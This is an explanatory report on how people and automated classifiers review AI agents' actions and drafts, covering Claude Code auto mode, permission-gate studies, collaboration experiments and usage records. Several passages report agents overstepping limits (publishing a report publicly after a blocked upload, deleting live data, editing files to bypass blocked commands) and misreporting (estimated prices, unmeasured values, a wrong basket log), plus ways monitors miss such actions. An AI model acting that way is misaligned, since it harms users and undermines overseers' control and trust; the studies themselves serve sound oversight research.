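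Real users can also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the way people reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effects, so even an attentive user could not have judged it. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show the script's code.

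### Drafts written for patients

Medicine offers closer evidence on text that a professional checks before it reaches an outsider. Many clinics let patients message their doctor through an online portal, and some portals use AI to draft the reply. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), primary care physicians reviewed such drafts, some of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine, most of the physicians missed critical mistakes, some with serious implications for safety. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Physicians still welcomed the drafts as a way to save time.

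"All but one" is a count of physicians, not of errors, so it doesn't give a catch rate. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and meets five of them has a 92% chance of missing at least one, so even a fairly good reviewer will eventually send out a bad reply. The result does show that professional knowledge and a duty to the reader are not enough to make a check reliable.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their burden had fallen.

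Reviewers can edit often and still catch few errors. A physician can cut two paragraphs from a draft, add a friendly closing line and leave wrong advice untouched. An organisation that counts edits as evidence of careful review could therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers find.

Dartmouth researchers studied how the drafts go wrong by analyzing 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). They compared real replies with drafts from the portal's own system and from six other models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Patient Care Online (2026) reported that the drafts often differed from what clinicians would write because they were too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, or failed to ask a relevant follow-up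 question.

The missing question is the hardest of these for a reviewer to notice, because the draft contains no visible error. The reviewer has to work out what a good reply would include and compare the draft with that. The shop faces the same difficulty if a customer reports a burning smell from a toaster and the agent explains the returns procedure correctly but doesn't tell them to unplug it.

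Automation bias makes this comparison less likely. A draft gives the reviewer a ready answer, and judging whether that answer is plausible takes less effort than working out the right one independently. The effect can be strong even in experts, as in the radiology experiment described earlier. Automation bias differs from approval fatigue because a misleading suggestion can affect the first case of the day as much as the hundredth.

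In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable or that it had shown evidence. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

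A physician answering their own patient may remember the case, whereas the shop's employee reads messages from strangers. But the employee can check many replies against the shop's short written returns policy, and most medical questions have no such reference. The employee could probably catch a larger share of the errors in routine claims about refunds than in advice on whether a damaged appliance is safe.

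### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design behind the 89% figure. Auto mode lets some actions through without a check. These include calls to tools that only read or search, actions that match narrow rules the user has set, and edits to files inside the current project, which the programmer can inspect and reverse later. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block each one.

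The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of a web page, because they can contain hostile instructions. The classifier follows more than 20 default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, reach into untrusted systems or interfere with other people's work. In one internal case, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

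A two-stage process keeps the number of interruptions low. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, it blocked 8.5%, or about 850 harmless actions. The second stage reasons through each blocked action more carefully, which reduced the false blocks to about 40. However, it also let through more actions that should have been blocked. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, while the complete process missed 17%.

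In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes does not give permission to overwrite their history. The 17% estimate is rough, because with only 52 actions the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person decides instead. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the process ends. People therefore mainly see cases where the agent is stuck, and never see the bad actions the classifier allows.

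This design needs changes before it can protect a public account. Auto mode takes permission from the user's messages, but on the shop's account the user is a customer, who may claim that an employee has already promised a refund. Permission would have to come from the shop's written rules instead. The reviewer would also need to see the order record to judge whether a reply about a parcel is true, but the customer's text in that record could contain instructions meant to mislead the reviewer.

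### How automated reviewers perform when limits are unclear

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allow such analysis. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

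These percentages do not measure how often harm occurs in either mode, because they cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful. If the systems flag about 160 manual sessions and 420 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, then about 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions are harmful, even though the modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. The result is compatible with auto mode being safer, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with the testers.

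Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on a different kind of task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the goal clear but not the limits, such as which files the agent could delete. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far. This was partly because 36.8% of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. But even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't.

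When the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. An organisation that checks only one channel could therefore miss what an agent does through another. If the shop reviews every reply but lets the agent update its help pages freely, a false statement about returns could reach customers through those pages.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues reused the same 128 tasks in November to test newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The automated reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went too far. They hardly distinguished these from acceptable actions. Codex, for instance, blocked 7% of the actions that went too far and 10% of the acceptable ones.

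Giving the reviewer a stronger model did not reduce the number of misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, and counting only misses would have made this look like a large improvement in safety.

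The main difficulty was missing information. Of the 143 bad actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the agent had to delete old files, and under the answer key it could delete only the user's own, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and asked the reviewers to judge the same actions again.

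| Product | Bad actions stopped, original request | Bad actions stopped, limits stated | Good actions stopped, original request | Good actions stopped, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 92% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 74–80% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 80% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original request differ slightly from those of the first run because the reviewers' decisions vary. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an action that exceeded them. Clear instructions therefore prevented errors as well as helping the reviewer catch them.

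Two of the remaining weaknesses matter for public text. The first is that a reviewer sometimes needs facts as well as rules. When the researchers ran a common test procedure with nine models, the reviewers missed 60% of wrongly cancelled computing jobs when they saw only the command, and 4% when they also saw the records showing whose job it was. The second is that Codex sometimes recognised that an action lacked permission but allowed it because the harm seemed small or reversible. It approved 16 of the 30 bad actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but of medium risk. A shop that wants its refund limits to hold without exception would do better to enforce them with ordinary software than to rely on a model's judgement.

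The experiment sets an upper limit on what stated rules can achieve, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key. A real company would have to write its rules without an answer key and would forget some cases. Still, the results explain why auto mode could block 89% of clearly dangerous commands and miss most of the ambiguous ones. A bad customer reply usually resembles the ambiguous commands, because whether a promised refund is acceptable depends on a policy that the reply does not include.

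In a separate pilot test of deliberate attacks with the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. By late 2026, auto mode was the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Aids to reviewers

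Reviewers may catch more errors when they can see more clearly what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first compared three ways to summarise an agent's work by having 12 people use all three to judge finished answers. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is only suggestive, because participants also took longest with the checklist and the tasks differed between the displays.

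The researchers then built the checklist into a fuller display and compared it with the standard one in the study of 12 employees. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took about 230 seconds to do so with the new display and 271 with the standard one. But judging by the published averages, participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% entirely because participants rejected fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one.

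The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement received a tick even if the agent had mistakenly reported meeting it. A summary for the shop's reviewer would have the same flaw if the agent wrote it. The reviewer would be safer with the order record and the relevant policy paragraph, taken directly from the shop's systems.

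Hossain and colleagues used such an independent record. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor, and the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from. The researchers tested four displays, each with 20 people.

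| Display | Bad requests stopped | Good requests stopped | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log and the user's original limits | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped too, but the adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 3.8-point reduction to a 19.7-point gain. It did not help with violations that ran through several steps, where each group approved seven of 30. At the shop's illustrative costs, moving from the first display to the last would raise the net gain from about 3.1 to 4.8 units per reply, even with twice the reading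 time and more false blocks. That estimate assumes that catch rates would stay the same when only 2% of replies are bad, which is doubtful.

A shop could measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by planting some, as Anthropic did with its swapped prompt. It would mix a few faulty replies into the queue, record whether the reviewer stops them, and make sure that the software never posts them. About 100 planted errors would show the catch rate to within ten percentage points, which would take some 50 days at two a day. As in visual search, the planted errors must look like real ones, because obvious mistakes would make the reviewer seem better than they are.

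Another idea is to ask people for fewer but larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought. But users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so they may not be catching more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which taking part in an agent's planning did not lead people to trust the agent appropriately.

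Yan's experiment tested two ways to reduce the number of decisions, and neither improved protection. In one group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Bad actions made up 70% of what these participants saw, compared with 39% for participants who reviewed all 18. Yet they stopped 53.9% of the bad actions, while those who reviewed all 18 stopped 59.6%. The difference is small for groups of this size, but it doesn't support the idea that reviewers catch more bad actions when they see mostly risky cases, at least when bad actions are already common.

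The other group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow these actions, forbid them or decide each time. Participants chose to decide each time in 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This group stopped only about 40% of the overreach. Yan describes a gap between stating a preference and committing to a rule. Part of this group joined after the random assignment had ended, which further complicates the result.

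Neither design let people examine one important decision thoroughly and reuse the result. The shop could have a product specialist write the answer about a recalled kettle and a colleague check it, then require the agent to post that text unchanged. An hour of careful work would replace dozens of half-minute checks, but an error in the approved text would reach every customer who asked.

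## Experiments comparing autonomy, partial review and close collaboration

A catch rate measures only how often a reviewer spots problems in an action or a finished text. The choice of mode also affects the work before review. A person who helps an agent plan can prevent errors that a reviewer would otherwise have to find, but a person who interferes too much can make good work worse. Researchers study these effects by giving an agent the same tasks in different modes and comparing the results.

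### One research agent in seven modes

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven modes of an agent that does machine learning research. Given a topic, the agent works through 23 stages in which it searches the literature, proposes hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, analyses the results and writes a paper. The researchers ran it on the same ten topics in every mode and varied the stages at which it received expert guidance or approval. Each paper got a quality score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance. Some runs produced no valid paper, usually because the software does not draft one without usable results.

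| Mode | Stages with guidance or approval | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid papers | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
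| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |
| CoPilot | The six stages covered by Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases of the work | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |

Human help at six chosen stages gave the best result, with seven acceptable papers, compared with two when the agent worked alone and five when it needed approval at every stage. The published acceptance rates leave out topics that yielded no paper, which favors the modes that more often failed to produce one. For example, Post-Experiment and Step-by-Step both have a rate of 50%, but Post-Experiment produced three acceptable papers and Step-by-Step produced five.

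Early help made the experiments feasible. On one topic, the guidance cut an unmanageable plan from 240 experimental combinations to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But Pre-Experiment produced only one more acceptable paper than Full-Auto, because an agent can still overstate the result of a sound experiment. Late help kept the conclusions within what the agent had measured but could not supply missing measurements, and four of the ten topics ended without a valid paper.

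One topic shows why a final check is not enough. The agent had to compare ways of testing a model on data held back from its training. In Full-Auto mode, it reported a result of zero for all eight methods. The software checks every number in a paper against the experiment's records, but these zeros passed because they were real measurements from a faulty experiment. A reviewer who saw only this paper could have rejected it but not repaired it. In CoPilot mode, the agent received guidance to make sure the methods gave different results, and its paper then reported real differences.

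The shop can help its agent by giving it the current returns policy and refund limits before it writes anything. Stating limits in advance also helped in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where coding agents then stopped trying to exceed them.

Liu and colleagues scripted the expert's interventions for the seven-mode experiment in advance. There was no live reviewer to get tired or approve things out of habit, so approval fatigue cannot explain the weaker result for Step-by-Step. The researchers suggest that approvals at unimportant stages added noise. But they also state that every mode received the same input at each stage it covered. Step-by-Step should therefore have included CoPilot's six interventions plus 17 others, most of them simple approvals, and it is hard to see why these would make a paper much worse.

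The gap of seven papers to five could plausibly be due to chance, since the researchers ran each topic only once per mode. If the two modes were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about two times in three. The gap between CoPilot and Full-Auto is harder to dismiss, as one of that size would arise by chance only about 7% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers ran Full-Auto three times per topic and kept the best paper, which raised mean quality to 5.62 without human help, although only three papers were accepted. At $3–15 per run, repeated attempts cost far less than an expert's time, but they did not replace the expert's advice.

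The amount of human help is also unclear. The results table lists six interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot could also pause when the system was uncertain, which might explain some of its extra interventions. Readers can't work out from these figures how much labour each acceptable paper would require.

Another weakness of the scores is that language models graded the benchmark. The score in the example with the zeros came from the agent's own final quality check, one of the stages where CoPilot received help. When Liu and colleagues switched off the software that verifies numbers, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five. A manual audit found that three of those five contained values the agent had never measured, so acceptance is a poor guide to whether a paper is accurate. On a larger set of 25 topics, for which the judges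 graded only the experiments and their analysis, CoPilot's advantage was much smaller, with a score of 0.648 out of 1 against 0.596 for Full-Auto.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research systems up to June 2026, also concludes that collaboration under human direction is more reliable than full autonomy. This conclusion is based on many separate studies of what AI does well and badly at each stage of research, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of modes with live researchers would be.

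### People and agents on the same task

Other experiments compare fewer modes but include real people. In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension whose agent shows each planned step for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can pause the agent, do part of the task and hand control back. The researchers tried it on 27 tasks on shopping, social and technical websites.

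*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later used in their studies of reviewers. Its developers tested the agent with a language model in place of the human user, on 162 questions that require browsing, reading files or running code. One simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agent's, while another ran on the same model but had extra information, including a human-written plan for solving each question.

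*ProSoftArena* (2026) tests agents on professional software. In one of its modes, a human expert watches the agent and takes over when it makes a serious error. In another, the expert helps only when the agent asks. The comparison used only VSCode, a code editor.

| Experiment and agent | Who helped | Agent alone | Agent with help | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot, GPT-4o | Three of the researchers | 48% | 95% | 89% |
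| CowPilot, Llama 8B | Three of the researchers | 4% | 81% | 89% |
| Magentic-UI, GPT-4o | Simulated user, stronger model | 30.3% | 42.6% | Not tested with this agent |
| Magentic-UI, GPT-4o | Simulated user, extra information | 30.3% | 51.9% | Not tested with this agent |
| ProSoftArena, GPT-5, harder tasks | Expert who takes over | 26.7% | 73.3% | Not reported |
| ProSoftArena, GPT-5, harder tasks | Expert who waits for a request | 26.7% | 33.3% | Not reported |

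Human help raised the agent's success rate in every row, but the two together did not always do better than the person alone. In CowPilot, people did slightly worse with the weak Llama model than without an agent, and slightly better with GPT-4o (95% against 89%). That lead amounts to fewer than two tasks, and the users were researchers who had built the tool. With GPT-4o, they took only 1.1 steps per task instead of 9.9, but that count leaves out the time they spent watching the agent.

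The same caution applies to the expert who took over in *ProSoftArena*. On the harder tasks, the expert intervened about three times per task and spent about 48 seconds operating the software, but also had to follow the rest of the work to know when to intervene. An employee who watches the shop's agent this closely could probably write many of the replies in the same time.

Simulated users can also make help look more effective than it is. The better-informed simulated user in *Magentic-UI* supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks because the agent had not produced one, so some of the gain came from a second attempt at the question. The developers also found that this user revealed the correct answer in up to 6% of tasks.

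When real people used the same system, the results were less encouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to complete three tasks with it at the same time. The participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve important actions. They ended with a wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and, as described earlier, ten of 12 calculations about aquarium tickets. In the wrong pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed the log. The study did not test the agent working alone, so these features may still have helped, but they were not enough to make the results reliable.

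Shao, Samuel and colleagues (*Collaborative Gym*, 2024) recruited 99 people with a relevant need or expertise. In 150 sessions, participants worked with an agent to plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper, or analyse a table of data. Person and agent could both edit the shared document and send messages at any time. Participants preferred the joint result to the fully autonomous agent's in 86% of the travel sessions, 66% of the writing sessions and 74% of the data sessions.

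Part of this advantage comes from information the autonomous agent never had. A traveller who wants quiet hotels and short walks can say so during a joint session, while an autonomous agent sees only the first request. The participants also judged work they had helped to produce, which may have made them more generous. Preferences matter less for many of the shop's questions, such as when a parcel will arrive, because they have only one correct answer. Close collaboration would probably help more with a public apology or an article, where the organisation has to decide what it wants to say.

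Collaboration also had drawbacks. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real people, such as an agent not reporting its progress. In simulations limited to 30 steps, a GPT-4o agent delivered a travel plan in 87% of cases when it worked alone but in only 74% with a simulated partner, though the plans the pair delivered were better on average. Real participants always finished because they kept pushing the work forward.

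How a person and an agent share control also matters. In a further test with 20 professional travel planners and data analysts, 70% preferred a version in which either could act at any time to one in which they had to take turns, though both versions used the same agent. If a company finds its collaborative mode slow, the cause may therefore be the software around the agent rather than collaboration itself.

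### Agents that decide when to ask

An agent that asked for help at the right moments would give an organisation most of the benefit of close collaboration for little human labour, but so far agents have asked too rarely. In *ProSoftArena*, GPT-5 failed almost three quarters of the harder tasks when working alone, yet it asked for help only about 0.3 times per task. It never asked on the easier tasks, although it failed 44% of them. That explains why the expert who could take over achieved much more than the expert who waited to be asked.

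The agent in *Magentic-UI* also rarely asked for help. It asked the better-informed simulated user in 10% of tasks and the stronger model in 4.3%, though it failed about 70% of the questions when working alone. Its developers had told it to interrupt the user only after other approaches had failed. They chose that instruction through informal testing because there is no record of the right moments to interrupt that they could test it against.

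Developers have since replaced the models these agents use. Newer models may estimate their own uncertainty better, but they still will not ask about possible errors they do not detect.

AutoResearchClaw has a feature, SmartPause, that estimates how uncertain the system is at each stage and consults the researcher when the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold adjusts with experience, so the agent pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it and carries on without asking where the researcher nearly always approves. Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately, so CoPilot's good result does not show that SmartPause works.

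Learning from approvals is risky when people approve without looking. Anthropic's testers allowed about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. A system that treated those approvals as considered judgements would ask less often, giving people fewer chances to notice errors. The shop could reduce this risk by having a second employee recheck a sample of approvals before the system learns from them.

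Magentic-UI also pauses according to the type of action, which does not require the agent to recognise its own uncertainty. Developers label each action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent may scroll a page without asking but must ask before it uploads a file. For ambiguous actions, such as clicking a button, a second model decides whether the agent must ask. Like the AWS guidance, this rule would probably require approval of every public reply.

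Interviews with 12 users of *Magentic-UI* suggest that people distinguish between permission requests and useful questions. Participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Several wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, for example about budget and diet before it recommended a restaurant. These findings would favour the consultant mode over approval of finished replies for unusual customer requests.

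### When a person and an AI do worse together

Most of these experiments compare assisted work only with the agent alone. An organisation that could also give the task to a person needs to know whether the combination does better than both the person alone and the agent alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured the person, the AI and the combination, which yielded 370 comparisons.

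On average, the combination did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two. The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. The gain over the person alone was 0.64, and the difference from the better of the two was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the results follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 means that a random result from the better performer would beat a random combined result about 56% of the time.

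When people did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person reduced performance by a *g* of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the included experiments found both patterns. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

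Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well can tell when the AI's advice is wrong. People who know it less well sometimes replace a correct answer with their own mistake. The shop's reviewer could do the same by changing an accurate statement about a warranty to an inaccurate one. A reviewer who can only release or block replies would just delay that one, which would do little harm in the shop's example.

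The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, in which people chose from fixed options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing. This difference is statistically significant, but the creative gain alone could be zero, because it comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons. The earlier suggestion that people may contribute more as editors than as approvers is based on this evidence.

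The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most used older predictive systems instead of generative AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. This is closer to an employee writing replies with an agent's advice than to a reviewer checking an agent's finished work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance.

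In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers. People working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but again did worse than the better of people or AI alone, with a *g* of −0.35 and a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This loss is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so it does not show that collaboration has become less effective. When the researchers removed outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

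In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This fits the idea that the shop's agent should find order details and an employee should decide on exceptions, instead of both judging everything. But the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test whether the division causes the improvement.

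Only 54 of the experiments in the newer analysis tested the AI alone, and their results varied greatly. AI agents found the papers for the analysis and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step, and a second AI agent found no incorrect figures in its own sample of 30. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it still gives little weight to the newest models.

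CowPilot's result with GPT-4o fits the pattern, because its users did better than the agent and the combination did slightly better than either. As agents improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and on those tasks a person's changes tend to lower average quality. The shop may still have reason to keep its reviewer, because an employee who makes ordinary replies slightly worse could reduce harm overall by stopping one false claim about a recalled kettle.

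### Field experiments with real audiences

Judges in laboratory experiments may not react as the public does. Three large studies measured what happened when AI took part in work for real customers, readers or applicants.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. In this form of close collaboration, the agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad. The teams made 11,024 ads. The researchers tested them on the social network X, where the ads appeared about 4.9 million times.

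Teams of one person and an AI agent produced 50% more ads per worker than pairs of people. If only people count as workers, each team with an AI made about three quarters as many ads as a human pair. Independent raters preferred the text from the AI teams and the images from the human pairs. On X, ads with better text tended to get more clicks and longer reading times, and ads with better images tended to have a lower cost per click, though some of these effects were too weak to rule out chance. Overall, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

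People working with the agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages, many of them instructions. Those who delegated more got better text, but their ads also resembled one another more. Uniform replies about late parcels would not harm the shop, but a publisher might lose readers if its articles all began to sound alike. Checking each article separately would not reveal the problem.

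Ju and Aral compared the AI teams only with human pairs, so their results do not show how well the agent's ads would have performed without the person's contribution.

Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* describes an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports that the jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main comparison covered 53,660 applications.

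Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. According to an earlier summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 18% more started work and 17% more were still employed after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted a worse result for the AI. Applicants accepted offers at similar rates in both groups and rated the interviews about equally.

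This experiment is closer to an autonomous public-facing system than the advertising study is. Each interview was a live conversation, so recruiters could not check the agent's words before the applicant heard them. They controlled only the decision that followed. A customer service agent could work the same way, answering questions immediately while an employee decides on refunds. But an unchecked error would be more serious in customer service, because customers rely on what the agent tells them, while an interviewer mainly collects information.

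eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI's interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review its interview notes as those from human interviews. The AI never made the hiring decision, so the experiment did not test full autonomy or whether the recruiters' judgement was necessary. The results show that an AI can successfully replace the interviewer when a person still makes that decision.

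*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examined a more limited use of AI in customer service, in which a system suggested replies to support staff, who decided what to send. The study compared staff who had the system with staff who did not have it yet. Ju and Aral cite an average productivity gain of 15%, with larger gains for less skilled workers. The company introduced the system before ChatGPT existed, and the study did not include an agent that answered customers alone. The study is useful mainly as history, since a shop must now decide whether an employee needs to see each reply at all.

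The shop could investigate that question without posting any unreviewed replies, because the draft the reviewer sees is the reply an autonomous agent would have posted. If the shop saved every draft along with the reviewer's version, a specialist could grade both without knowing which was which. Ten days of questions would give 3,000 drafts, about 60 of them bad, which is enough to estimate the reviewer's catch rate to within about 12 percentage points. The comparison would also show how often the reviewer made a good reply worse. Measuring how much customers value a faster answer would still require a live trial.

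## Usage records and surveys of the modes people choose

In experiments, researchers assign each participant a mode. In ordinary use, people and companies choose the mode, and habit, default settings and time pressure can influence their choice. Usage records show what people did, but only within the product that recorded it. Surveys cover more of the work, but people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

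### From approving each step to stepping in

The largest body of records comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The paper draws on whole sessions from Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not join the calls into sessions, so it had to assess each one separately.

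Claude, an AI model, read each call with its surrounding instructions and conversation, rated its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and estimated whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. The researchers could not read the customers' data because of privacy rules, so they checked Claude's ratings against internal data where they could.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. It typically lasts about 45 seconds.

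Anthropic interprets this as a shift from action approval to monitoring, with as much supervision as before. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

These figures could also describe people who gradually stop checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. An interruption also doesn't prove that the user caught a mistake. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, in 32% the user supplied missing context or a correction, in 17% the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

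The switch to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If it did, and sessions in both modes had similar numbers of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns under automatic approval and only 1% under manual approval, which seems unlikely. Experienced users probably also interrupt more within each mode, either because they watch more closely or because they attempt harder tasks.

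The comparison also mixes experience with heavy use. It includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the results in February had averaged almost five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it more from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have switched to automatic approval as soon as they discovered the setting.

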